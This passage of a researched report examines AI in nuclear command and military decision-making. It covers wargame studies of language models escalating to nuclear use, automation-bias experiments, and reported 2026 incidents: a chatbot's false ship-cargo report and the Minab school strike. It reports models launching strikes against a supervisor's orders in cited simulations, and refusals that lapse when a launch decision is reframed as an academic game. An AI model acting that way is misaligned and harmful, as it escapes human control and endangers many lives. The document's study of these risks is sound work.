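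Some of the instructions pushed the same way. In one scenario, the models read that "the side that strikes first will likely survive and dominate". GPT-5.2's change under a deadline is also hard to interpret, because the scenarios with deadlines had different stories, including an expected nuclear attack and a plot to overthrow the government. Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story, but thinks the deadline is the likelier cause because each model behaved consistently across scenarios.

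A different test of the same GPT model produced much milder results. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), by Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, uses 151 short scenarios about nuclear policy, each with a real country as the decision-maker. Eight models, including GPT-5.2, answered each multiple-choice question five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time. Nuclear threats were more common, at 8% to 22% of answers.

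These percentages are not directly comparable with Payne's, because a game gives a model many turns in which to escalate. But the gap is too wide to quote either result as the rate at which "AI" recommends nuclear weapons. The rate depends on the question, the scoring and the choices on offer. Jensen and colleagues did not let the models choose to consult allies, send a private message or ask for more information, which a cautious adviser might suggest first. When they added "none of the above" to a sample of the escalation questions, the models picked it 19% of the time.

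Their most useful finding for decision support is that the models often answered the same question differently. All five answers to an escalation question agreed only 43% of the time. For 24% of the questions, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, so an officer who asked twice could get a nuclear threat the first time and something milder the second.

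The models' answers also varied with the country making the decision. Averaged across the models, nuclear threats or nuclear use made up 31% of the answers when the decision-maker was North Korea and 10% when it was the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this difference bias, because countries' real nuclear doctrines differ and the models sometimes cited those doctrines.

Language can also change a model's recommendation. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models in a game where only their side had nuclear weapons and a launch meant certain victory. Some recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Several models refused to answer when asked outright whether to launch, but all nine took part when the same decision was a move in an academic game, so such refusals are a weak safeguard.

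### What a game without human staff cannot show

In the games run by Rivera and Payne, the model acts as the leader, so its recommendations are always carried out. A real adviser's recommendations go to people who can question them, compare them with other advice or ignore them. A simulation without those people can't show whether staff would notice a mistake, or whether a leader would listen to the staff or to the software. It also leaves out the work of handling the software's output. Payne's models wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning, or nearly 1,200 per decision. An officer reading at normal speed would need about five minutes to get through that much, so someone would have to rely on a summary during a real warning.

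Comparisons with human players provide limited evidence. Payne reports that Lamparth and colleagues found in 2024 that language models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six newer models, working without human staff, with groups of students in four crisis exercises. The models chose the same action as the students 25% to 54% of the time in the first round and 16% to 33% in the second. Each choice had three to six options, so agreement in the second round was about what random choice would produce.

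A model can disagree with students without being wrong, and people also use nuclear weapons in games. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes a wargame that Schneider and colleagues ran with military officers, officials and academics. In one scenario, some groups had a way to hack the enemy's nuclear command system, and between 11% and 21% of those groups launched a nuclear attack. Players also know that nobody will die. Nuclear use by a language model in a game is therefore a reason to test the model further, but it doesn't establish what the model would recommend in a real crisis.

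### Do people follow bad advice?

Bad advice does harm only if someone acts on it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, makes that more likely. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, leads people to reject a machine's advice when they should accept it. In 1988, the combat system of the US warship *Vincennes* correctly identified an approaching aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew disbelieved it and shot the airliner down, killing 290 people.

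Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied both errors in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. They used representative samples in the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan and South Korea, and city dwellers in China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. Most then received a recommendation, which they believed came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

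People were more likely to change their answer when they read that the adviser had been through extensive testing. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to relying on it, those with a little experience trusted it too much, and the most experienced judged more accurately how much to trust it.

Three years later, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the comparison group. The AI was right in about half of those rounds. When it was wrong, it had an estimated 8.3% chance of misleading a cadet and an 18.2% chance of misleading someone in the comparison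 group.

Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the difference, though they say they cannot prove it. Another possible explanation is that the cadets were better at the task. In untimed practice rounds, they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52%, barely better than guessing. People who can't tell the aircraft apart have good reason to take advice. The gap remained after a statistical adjustment for practice scores, but in the same analysis a person's background in AI made no measurable difference. The study is good evidence that these cadets were harder to mislead, but much weaker evidence that teaching officers about AI would have the same effect.

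Both groups failed to follow correct AI advice in about 45% of the rounds, which Kahn and colleagues count as algorithm aversion. This figure probably exaggerates the problem. The analysis covers about as many rounds as there were easy rounds with AI advice, which suggests it includes people whose first answer was already right and who had nothing to change.

The aircraft task also differs from nuclear warning. In the easy rounds, a careful person could check the AI's advice against the picture. In the hard rounds, one of the aircraft's features was hidden, so nobody could tell by looking whether the advice was right. The researchers therefore left those rounds out of their measure of automation bias. But an officer who receives an AI summary of hundreds of sensor reports is in a situation more like the hard rounds. The experiment also did not test what happens when software fails to raise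 an alarm and nobody notices, although a missed attack is one of the errors that commanders fear most.

### Threats backed by an automatic launch

Schwartz and Horowitz studied software that launches weapons rather than software that gives advice. They asked whether a nuclear threat is more believable when a machine would carry it out. The reasoning comes from the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver throws the steering wheel out of the window, the other has to swerve to avoid a crash.

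In Schwartz and Horowitz's scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and President Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. The warning has three versions. The first is vague. In the second, Putin threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon and keeps the final decision. In the third, an AI system will launch automatically if it detects a NATO attack. The researchers showed the scenario to 800 members of the British public in 2023, to about 1,060 more in 2024 with milder wording, and then to 117 members of Parliament.

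In the first survey, people put the chance of Russian nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher, and the risk of an accidental launch about 13 points higher, when the launch was automatic than when Putin would decide. Both effects appeared again in the second survey. The members of Parliament put the chance of nuclear use at about 39% in both cases, and their estimates of the risk of an accident did not differ significantly. Even so, they were about nine points less likely to support defying the threat when the launch was automatic. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimates for a machine, or may have thought it easier to justify backing down to one.

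These opinions about risk don't measure how often an automatic system would fail. They are more useful as evidence about incentives. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of nuclear use, but a state that wanted to frighten an opponent could gain something by appearing to give up that control. However, the effect on the politicians was modest, and explicit threats of either kind made the public more willing to raise defence spending.

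### From the laboratory to real command

The findings that language models escalate and that people trust machines are not enough to show that AI advice will make nuclear war more likely. A model would also have to give the same advice in a real command system as in a game, the advice would have to reach a commander, and the commander would have to accept it. The simulations test only the first step, and only roughly. The aircraft experiment tests whether people accept a simple label, not a plan for a crisis. None of these experiments measures whether a model's tendencies change the decisions of people who work with it, which Jensen and colleagues list as a task for future research.

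Defenders of military AI reply that trained staff would catch bad advice. The West Point results support them, with the limits already described, although cadets are not the senior officers who would brief a president. Trained staff can also introduce errors themselves. Schwartz and Horowitz recount that the Soviet Union built a computer program called VRYAN to estimate the risk of an American first strike. Its staff mostly fed it information that fitted their existing fears, which biased its output. That output contributed to a scare in 1983, when Soviet nuclear forces went to higher readiness during a NATO exercise.

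AI may also reduce the number of people available to catch mistakes. Kahn and colleagues report that a US Army corps using the Maven Smart System needed only 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. Most people in the larger cell were not there to check for errors, but they might still have spotted some.

Changing how a model is instructed and configured may also reduce escalation. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, a direct reply to Rivera's study, Elbaum and Panter (2025) reran that study's neutral scenario with a small model called Mistral-7B. Telling the model to think about ways to de-escalate before it acted cut its average escalation score by 57%. Reducing the randomness of its output almost to zero cut the score by 48%. The de-escalation instruction also eliminated nuclear actions, of which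 there had been roughly six in ten simulations.

This shows that careful instructions can make a large difference with almost no effort, at least for one small model. But instructions can also have the opposite effect. When Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible, DeepSeek chose nuclear options 8 percentage points more often, and GPT-5.2 and GLM about 4 points more often. The other five models showed no significant change. A frightened staff officer might well write such sentences in a real crisis. A low escalation score also doesn't mean that a model gives good advice, since a program that always recommended doing nothing would score very well, even during a real attack.

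The evidence on whether better models would be safer is mixed. The difference between GPT-4-Base and the other models in Rivera's study suggests that training matters. Payne thinks training may also explain why GPT-5.2 stopped short of choosing all-out war even when it was about to lose. But *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* cites other simulations in which stronger reasoning did not prevent catastrophic actions, and in which models launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders. A model that answers more consistently is not necessarily safer either. In the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most consistent answers about escalation and recommended no escalation more often than any other model, but it also chose to use nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

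## How does an error in one function reach the others?

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a US intelligence report stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. US forces prepared to board the ship. The claim was false and came from an AI chatbot. CNN made the episode public on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026).

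### From a chatbot to a boarding party

An analyst at Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot about the ship, using intelligence related to its manifest, or cargo list. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) reports that the chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other signals) and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. Its familiar format apparently made it look like conventional analysis.

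CNN relied on four unnamed sources. According to the extract in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), two said that armed personnel were preparing to board, and one of those two and a third source said that military aircraft were in the air. Just before the planned operation, officials looked more closely at the report, discovered the chatbot's role and called off the boarding. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". That is one person's judgement, and China might only have protested, but a boarding could also have led to shooting between the forces of two nuclear-armed states.

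CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, and neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific responded to its questions. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) points out that it is also unknown exactly how the analyst used AI and how officials found the mistake. The chatbot may have invented the nuclear components, repeated a bad intercept or followed a leading question, and each fault would need a different remedy.

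Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who runs a wargaming programme at Stanford University, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to ask where their data came from. In her view, AI makes it much easier to feel confident in an assessment and harder to see its sources. The problem grows when a report leaves the office that wrote it. CNN found that US military and intelligence organisations use different AI systems and safety procedures, and have no single standard for verifying the systems' output. An officer who received the ship report could not assume that anyone had checked it in a particular way.

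The published accounts describe an error that passed from intelligence analysis into an armed operation against another nuclear power's ship, but they do not suggest that the report reached US nuclear command.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war, two cruise missiles hit a primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission attributed the strike to the United States and reported 157 people killed, 123 of them children. Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults.

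The school had once belonged to a neighbouring Revolutionary Guard base. Just Security reports that between 2013 and 2016 a fence went up between them, the watchtowers came down and three public entrances opened. People briefed on the preliminary investigation told The New York Times (2026) that officers at Central Command, which ran the war, created the target coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data.

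One analyst had noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a tool with no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on reporting by the Los Angeles Times. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating its record.

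Maven's role is less clear. According to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026), people involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg that Maven's recommended targets that day included the school. They also said that some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) reports that some expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, which it did not do. Its headline goes further than Bloomberg's evidence, which also covers outdated records and deep cuts to the staff who protect civilians. Palantir, which makes Maven, told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data.

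People did have warnings from other systems. Senior commanders bypassed alerts in military databases that intelligence about Iranian targets was badly out of date, according to CNN's sources in Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency" as they rushed to supply targets at the start of the war. It is not known whether the staff who relied on Maven saw those alerts. The Pentagon had still not published its investigation on 23 October, so most of this account rests on unnamed sources.

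The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), another summary of Bloomberg's reporting, describes dozens of changes that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made to the platform after the strike. Maven can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. It still cannot correct the official databases, so another program that uses the same record may repeat the error.

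### AI errors, data errors and human errors

News coverage has described both cases as AI failures, but the mistakes began in different places.

| | Chinese ship | Minab school |
|---|---|---|
| AI error | The chatbot misidentified the cargo | None established in how the software worked; Maven reportedly recommended a site with a wrong record |
| Data error | Unknown, because the underlying intelligence is secret | The official database listed a school as a military site |
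| Human error | The analyst circulated a false finding | Staff did not update the record; commanders reportedly bypassed warnings; some staff trusted Maven too much |
| Last check | Officials re-examined the intelligence and stopped the operation | No check stopped the strike |

A more accurate chatbot might have prevented the false report about the ship, but a more accurate model would not have saved the school if it had relied on the same incorrect record. Keating calls the ship report a textbook case of automation bias, the tendency that the aircraft-identification experiments measured. This is plausible but unproven, since nobody has described what checks the analyst made.

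Both cases had a human in the loop. Retired General David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision at Minab, and the Pentagon says that commanders approve every strike. That approval is a weak safeguard when the person approving a target sees the same record that the software used to propose it.

### Why two kinds of sensor must agree

The US requires two independent kinds of sensor for missile warning, a stricter rule than the one for ordinary targeting. Specialists call this requirement dual phenomenology. Infrared satellites and radars observe different physical phenomena, so the same thing rarely fools both. In October 1960, for example, the rising moon caused a false alarm on radar because it returns a radio echo, but it has no hot exhaust for an infrared satellite to detect.

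Requiring ground radar to confirm a satellite's report of an attack has two drawbacks. Confirmation arrives minutes after the report, because the radar cannot detect a missile until it climbs above the horizon. A real attack is also slightly more likely to go unconfirmed. If each sensor detects 99% of attacks and their failures are independent, only about 98% of attacks will be detected by both. The United States accepts these drawbacks because a false alarm could lead to a nuclear war.

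The best-known such false alarm occurred in the Soviet Union on 26 September 1983, when a new satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the alarm false and did not report an attack to his superiors. The usual explanation is that the satellites had picked up sunlight reflected from high clouds. Sunlit clouds can look like rocket exhaust to an optical sensor, but they do not look like incoming warheads to a radar, and Soviet ground radars detected no warheads.

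Petrov had to judge the alarm before radar could confirm or rule out an attack. He later explained that a real first strike would have involved far more than five missiles, and that he did not fully trust the new system. His reasoning was another independent check because none of it came from the satellites. If he had instead read a computer's assessment that a small American strike was likely, based on the same fears that Soviet staff were then feeding into their VRYAN program, five missiles might have looked like confirmation. He would still have been in the loop, but with less independent reason to doubt the alarm.

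### How a shared component defeats two checks

A common-cause failure is a single fault that makes several supposedly independent systems fail together. A simple calculation shows how much damage such a fault can do. Its numbers are illustrative and do not describe any real warning system.

Suppose two channels, one infrared and one radar, each wrongly report an attack once in 1,000 assessments. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong together once in 1,000 × 1,000, or once in a million assessments. Now suppose that 10% of each channel's errors come from a component they share, and that a fault in it always misleads both. The shared component alone makes them wrong together once in 10,000 assessments. The other errors remain independent and add very little:

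P(both wrong) = β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)² = 0.0001 + 0.00000081 ≈ 1 in 9,900

Here *p* is each channel's error rate and β (beta) is the share of its errors that come from the common component. The two channels now err together about a hundred times as often. At 1,000 assessments a year, a joint false alarm would occur about once every ten years instead of once every thousand years.

| Share of errors from the common component | Both channels wrong together |
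|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.1% | about 1 in 500,000 |
| 1% | about 1 in 91,000 |
| 10% | about 1 in 9,900 |
| All | 1 in 1,000 |

Even when only one error in 1,000 comes from the common component, joint errors are twice as frequent as they would be if the functions shared no component.

Better sensors would hardly reduce joint errors. In the 10% case, making the unshared parts of both channels ten times as reliable would cut joint errors by less than 1%. Adding a third channel that used the same component would do no better, but adding a fully independent one would make simultaneous errors in all the channels a thousand times rarer. An engineer who wants to reduce joint errors should therefore start with what the channels share.

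β is hard to measure. Each channel's own errors show up fairly often, but joint errors are rare, and staff may not realise that two programs depend on the same supplier or database. A warning centre could know both channels' error rates precisely and still be off by a factor of a hundred in estimating how often they will fail together.

### Shared models, data feeds and summaries

A shared component could be a model, a data feed or a program that summarises the results. One detector is unlikely to score both infrared images and radar echoes, but a language model could plausibly process the reports from both sensors. If it misclassified an exercise as a real alert because of the message format, it could do so with both reports. Using models from two companies would reduce the risk but might not remove it, since language models are trained on much of the same public text.

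Minab is a real example of a shared data feed. Several reviews should have made a mistake less likely. But if every reviewer starts from the same outdated database record, five reviews may be little better than one, even when the reviewers are careful and work in separate offices. The calculation for two sensors applies to human checkers too.

A summary layer is a less noticeable route for errors. In Iran, Maven merged its sources into what the Pentagon calls a "common operating picture", according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. This saves staff from comparing many screens, but a commander who sees only the combined picture may not know whether a conclusion rests on three sources or on one source that arrived by three routes. In the ship case, the chatbot drew on both public and secret information. A reader could have taken its conclusion as agreement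 between the two, when the chatbot may have misread either one. The US practice of telephoning the sensor sites during a missile alert is valuable because it bypasses the summary.

An intelligence error can also change how staff interpret an early-warning alarm. In the earlier detector example, the chance that an alarm was real rose from about 0.2% to about 69% once a crisis made an attack more likely. If an AI-assisted report wrongly stated that an adversary was preparing to strike, staff who believed it would treat the next alarm as probably real when it was almost certainly false. Inspectors could test the satellites, radars and warning software and find nothing wrong.

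An error can also spread from cyber defence. Suppose software wrongly reports that an intruder has taken over the link to a radar site, and staff disconnect the site as a precaution. The warning centre would have only infrared sensors left for that region, just when officers were worrying about an attack. They could waive the two-sensor rule, which could let a false infrared alarm pass unchallenged, or keep it and perhaps be unable to confirm a real attack.

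Before either incident, retired Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the first director of Project Maven, warned in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that errors could spread indirectly through connected systems, and that nuclear decision-makers may not know that AI has shaped their view of events. He lists image recognition in Maven and language models used for mission analysis among the applications that could influence these decision-makers. No public evidence shows that an AI error has reached a nuclear warning, but the ship report followed part of a similar route, from an analyst to commanders who did not know that a chatbot had helped to write it.

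### Errors in orders

Automation could also remove independent checks on orders as they move down the chain of command. Torges (2026) argues in *Single points of failure in military AI command* that officers and soldiers provide such checks today. They mostly obey, but they can question an order that does not fit what they see, delay a reckless one or refuse one that is plainly unlawful. The people below a headquarters therefore do not automatically carry out a bad order.

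Machines that replace those people would lack this independence. In the US Air Force's plans for "loyal wingman" drones, one crewed aircraft directs several uncrewed ones. The next step is a lead drone that receives a general objective, such as suppressing air defences in one area, and divides the work among the rest. If armed forces automated further layers in the same way, a few people or computers would control a large share of the force. A hacker, a person planning a coup or an AI system pursuing the wrong goal would then need to control only one point. Torges thinks the danger would grow well before full automation, since it depends on how few points control a decisive part of the force.

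No country has such a force yet, and Torges may put too much trust in the people at the bottom of the chain of command. They can refuse an order only if they can see that it is wrong. A crew launching a cruise missile from far away works from coordinates and would have had no reason to suspect that the Minab target was a school. The ship case supports Torges better, because officials had time to look again and the freedom to stop the operation. An automated force would have carried on unless someone had built in a check on the original report.

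Corrupted orders and faulty intelligence need different defences. Nuclear forces already use codes to prove that an order is genuine, but a code would not have stopped a boarding that commanders themselves ordered because of a false report. Limiting how much depends on any one component, which Torges calls containment, could help against both.

### When shared systems catch more than they spread

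Sharing can also prevent errors. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, March 2026) cited former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign who blamed the Minab strike on human analysts. Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made the same error. Software can compare old and new satellite images of thousands of sites, and even an internet search could have revealed the school. Later reporting that Maven recommended the site weakens the claim that AI had no part in the strike, but not the argument that a well-designed check would have caught the mistake.

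Too little sharing also contributed to the Minab strike. One tool had the correct information in 2019, but the target database was not connected to it. The two systems did not serve as independent checks because nobody compared them. A link between them would have made the strike less likely. An automatic comparison with a public map service, which some targeting experts proposed to the Los Angeles Times, could have added information from outside the military.

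A common platform is also easier to test and repair. One set of changes to Maven could in principle help all its users. With dozens of separate programs, engineers would have to find and fix the same fault many times and would probably miss some copies.

The strength of this argument depends on what the shared system replaces. If a task has only one real check, as the Minab target effectively did, almost any improvement to that check is a gain, but a shared system that replaces two independent checks has to be far better to make up for the lost independence. In the illustrative calculation, each channel's error rate would have to fall from one in 1,000 to about one in 100,000 for the linked channels to be as safe as the separate ones. Testing and patching might improve everyday software a hundredfold, but nobody should assume the same for missile warning.

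The cross-check also has to use information with a different origin and show people any disagreement. Maven adds evidence if it compares a target record with fresh commercial images, but comparing it with a copy of the database the record came from only raises confidence. A program that merges two conflicting sources into one answer with moderate confidence hides the conflict that an analyst most needs to see.

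Someone must then have time to act on the warning. Admiral Charles Cooper, the head of Central Command, said AI could help planners do hours or days of work in seconds. Defense One (2026) concluded from the Minab case that Maven lets the targeting process move faster than people can validate its steps. US forces struck about 1,000 targets on the first day, an average of one every 86 seconds. Many had been on target lists for years, so staff did not have to judge each from scratch, but they had little time to recheck them all. If commanders bypassed the existing alerts, as CNN's sources claim, adding more alerts to Maven would not be enough.

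The evidence so far does not show that sharing has made targeting safer overall. In *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, Shabibi (2026) finds no evidence that Maven's AI reduced harm or improved accuracy. Civilian deaths can also rise because a faster process leads to more strikes, so this does not prove that Maven made targeting less accurate. A fair test would compare the proportion of mistaken targets with and without Maven, but the Pentagon has not published those figures.

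Patching works best on faults that appear in ordinary use. Maven's users can report a mislabelled building, and engineers can check whether an update fixes it. But all of those users could miss a fault that appears only when satellite data indicate an attack during a crisis. An update can also introduce a new fault for everyone on the platform.

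## Why is a technology used in so many systems hard to govern?

The chatbot that misidentified a Chinese ship's cargo was an intelligence analysis tool, and the outdated record behind the Minab strike came from a conventional targeting database. A rule about AI in nuclear command would not have covered either system, even though the first error nearly led US forces to board a nuclear-armed rival's ship. To reduce the nuclear risks of AI, governments must decide which systems to regulate and how to check that other states comply. Both tasks are harder than they were for missiles, but some of the usual arguments for giving up are weaker than they seem.

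### Where a nuclear system begins

As Shanahan explains, US doctrine separates the President's authority over nuclear operations (NC2) from the means of exercising it (NC3). The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and a far larger number of ordinary military networks and sensors feed into them or could.

Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into NC3. This claim is hard to reconcile with General Cotton's stated plans for modernising NC3. Shanahan's other claim, that AI will almost certainly enter the neighbouring systems, has better support.

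This makes it hard to decide what a rule should cover. A rule that applies only to NC3 misses the intelligence that helps a president judge whether a reported attack is plausible, but one that applies to everything that might inform a nuclear decision covers Maven, most reconnaissance satellites and the chatbots that staff use to draft reports. Governments have mostly chosen narrow wording. Nazir and Imtiaz (2026) point out in *The Algorithm and the Bomb* that the 2024 understanding between Presidents Biden and Xi covers the launch decision but not AI in the systems that precede it.

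AI is hard to govern partly because it is hard to define. SIPRI's *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) notes that states have no agreed vocabulary for military AI. Limits based on technical features, such as a model's size, also go out of date quickly as models become more efficient. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes opposite problems with two definitions in talks on autonomous weapons. Critics say the US definition is so broad that it could include naval mines and heat-seeking missiles. Another influential definition covers only systems that expand their own abilities beyond human expectations, which excludes nearly everything in use.

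Simmons-Edler and colleagues would instead regulate a system by what it does. Their rules would cover any system that could not work without machine learning and that used it to contribute to decisions or advice about lethal force. Such a system would be covered even if a human approved the final step.

Maven's target recommendations at Minab would probably meet this test, but the chatbot in the ship case probably would not, because the analyst asked it about a cargo, not about whether to use force. Its answer became part of a decision about force only when the report reached commanders. A definition that classifies software by its purpose can therefore miss a system whose output someone later uses for another purpose.

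One option is to apply rules to the information rather than the equipment. Shanahan wants US officials to require disclosure whenever generative AI has contributed to an assessment that supports nuclear planning. This wouldn't require a complete list of upstream systems, but every office would have to pass the disclosure on. The ship report shows how easily that could fail, because its standard format apparently hid the chatbot's role.

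Narrow rules can still be useful despite the scope problem. A ban on letting a machine launch nuclear weapons would be valuable even if it did nothing about the use of AI in intelligence reports. The problem is most serious for any attempt to draw a single boundary and apply the same rule to everything inside it.

### Telling one use from another

Even if states agreed on scope, they would still have to tell permitted AI from prohibited AI. Almost all military technology has some civilian use, yet states have limited some weapons and failed to limit others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains much of this variation with two properties of the technology.

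*Distinguishability* is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. When it is low, inspectors must look more closely to detect cheating. *Integration* is how far the technology has spread through the armed forces and the economy. When it is high, a close look at one system can expose secrets about many others. Arms control is hardest when distinguishability is low and integration is high, because an inspection close enough to detect cheating would reveal too much. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone" and expect AI to fall into it.

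Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology also look alike, since a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can enrich it for bombs. But unlike AI, nuclear plants are separate from the rest of a country's armed forces, so inspectors who visit them learn little about anything else. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use international inspectors for industrial espionage, but they mentioned no security risk beyond the civil nuclear programme. States later accepted intrusive inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968.

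The table applies Vaynman and Volpe's criteria to both technologies. Its AI column goes further than their own brief discussion of AI.

| Criterion | Production of nuclear material | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Physical appearance | Civilian and military plants look the same | Civilian and military users can run the same chips and code |
| Development | The same until the final stage of making a weapon | Often the same methods, and sometimes the same model |
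| Deployment | A weapons programme can at first pass for a civilian one | Both run on ordinary computers and in data centres |
| Speed of conversion | Faster as a state builds up material | Sometimes only a change of instructions |
| Range of uses | Few, mainly electricity and deterrence | Very many, in both civilian and military life |
| Cost of one more use | High | Low, because software is cheap to copy |
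| What the theory predicts | Agreement with intrusive inspections | No verifiable agreement |

Cold War arms control gives the theory some support. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. The Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as its missiles, so Washington demanded inspections of both, and Moscow refused. By the late 1960s the Soviet Union was putting missiles in underground silos, while its space rockets stayed on large, well-known launch pads. American intelligence could then tell the two apart, and the United States stopped demanding inspections in the arms talks of the 1970s.

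As satellites took on more military and civilian jobs, inspecting them became more sensitive. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that a comprehensive ban on anti-satellite weapons would be impossible to verify, and that the disclosures from inspections could "create an unacceptable risk".

The evidence is thinner for AI itself. Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 technologies over 29 periods, and only five of those periods fall in the dead zone. States reached no agreement in four of them, and in the fifth they agreed to the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification system. One of the four concerns motor vehicles, which governments have had little reason to limit. Vaynman and Volpe also excluded enabling technologies such as electricity, reasoning that states gain little from restraining them and that including them would have made the theory look stronger than it deserved.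 Their forecast for AI therefore extrapolates to a kind of technology they did not test.

The theory also treats AI as a single technology. *The GPT Dilemma* (2024) observes that military and commercial drones use different models from those that the leading AI companies develop. Civilian and military models are more likely to resemble each other in scientific and engineering research. Simmons-Edler and colleagues, by contrast, describe the gap between civilian and military AI as unusually small. Both can be correct, because a model that recognises rocket plumes in infrared data has few other users, while a language model has millions. Vaynman and Volpe's scheme would place the plume detector closer to nuclear technology, though a government might still refuse to let inspectors into a missile-warning centre.

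Besides telling military AI from civilian AI, inspectors would have to tell one military use from another. Early warning and the targeting of a rival's missiles are both military uses, so an inspector who knew that a program belonged to an air force would still not know whether it protected nuclear forces or threatened them.

A favourable technology is also not enough to sustain an agreement. Long-range missiles are in the scheme's easiest zone for arms control, yet the last treaty limiting US and Russian nuclear warheads, New START, expired in February 2026. Vaynman and Volpe accept that politics matters too and claim only that technology has a separate effect.

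If limits on possessing AI are impossible to verify, Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating states' behaviour instead, since other states can often observe its effects. But a response would then come only after the damage is done, which may be tolerable for a cyberattack on a bank but not for a mistaken nuclear launch.

### What an inspector could check

Nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked identical from outside. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, experts built a detector that told the two apart by the neutrons coming from their warheads. Uranium enrichment also scatters particles that inspectors can find some distance away, but *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) finds no obvious equivalent for AI.

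Suppose two states agreed that AI could search satellite images for missile launches but not for mobile launchers. Even after an inspector approved the program, the operator could keep a prohibited version on a drive in another building or install new parameters the following week. With a language model, new instructions might be enough to change what it searches for. A single inspection would establish only what the software did that day. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that, even without an update, the behaviour of models that advise commanders may drift over time in ways that operators cannot detect.

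Several recent proposals focus on computer chips, which are physical objects that factories make and inspectors can count. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent ways to check what AI chips are doing:

- security features inside the chips that record their activity
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure electricity use and other physical signs
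- protected channels for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- ordinary intelligence work

Chip-based verification methods would compare the models, data and code that a state declared with what its chips had run. Baker and colleagues think that states could eventually trust such checks, but that cheats could probably evade the technical ones until engineers have done much more research. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives a similarly optimistic assessment of what is feasible, but cautions that most methods need years of work.

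A more basic limit is that Baker and colleagues designed their scheme for projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. They acknowledge that much smaller systems may often be enough for narrow military purposes. The networks described earlier, which searched for Chinese missile sites and studied Russian satellites, would be far smaller than the projects the scheme covers.

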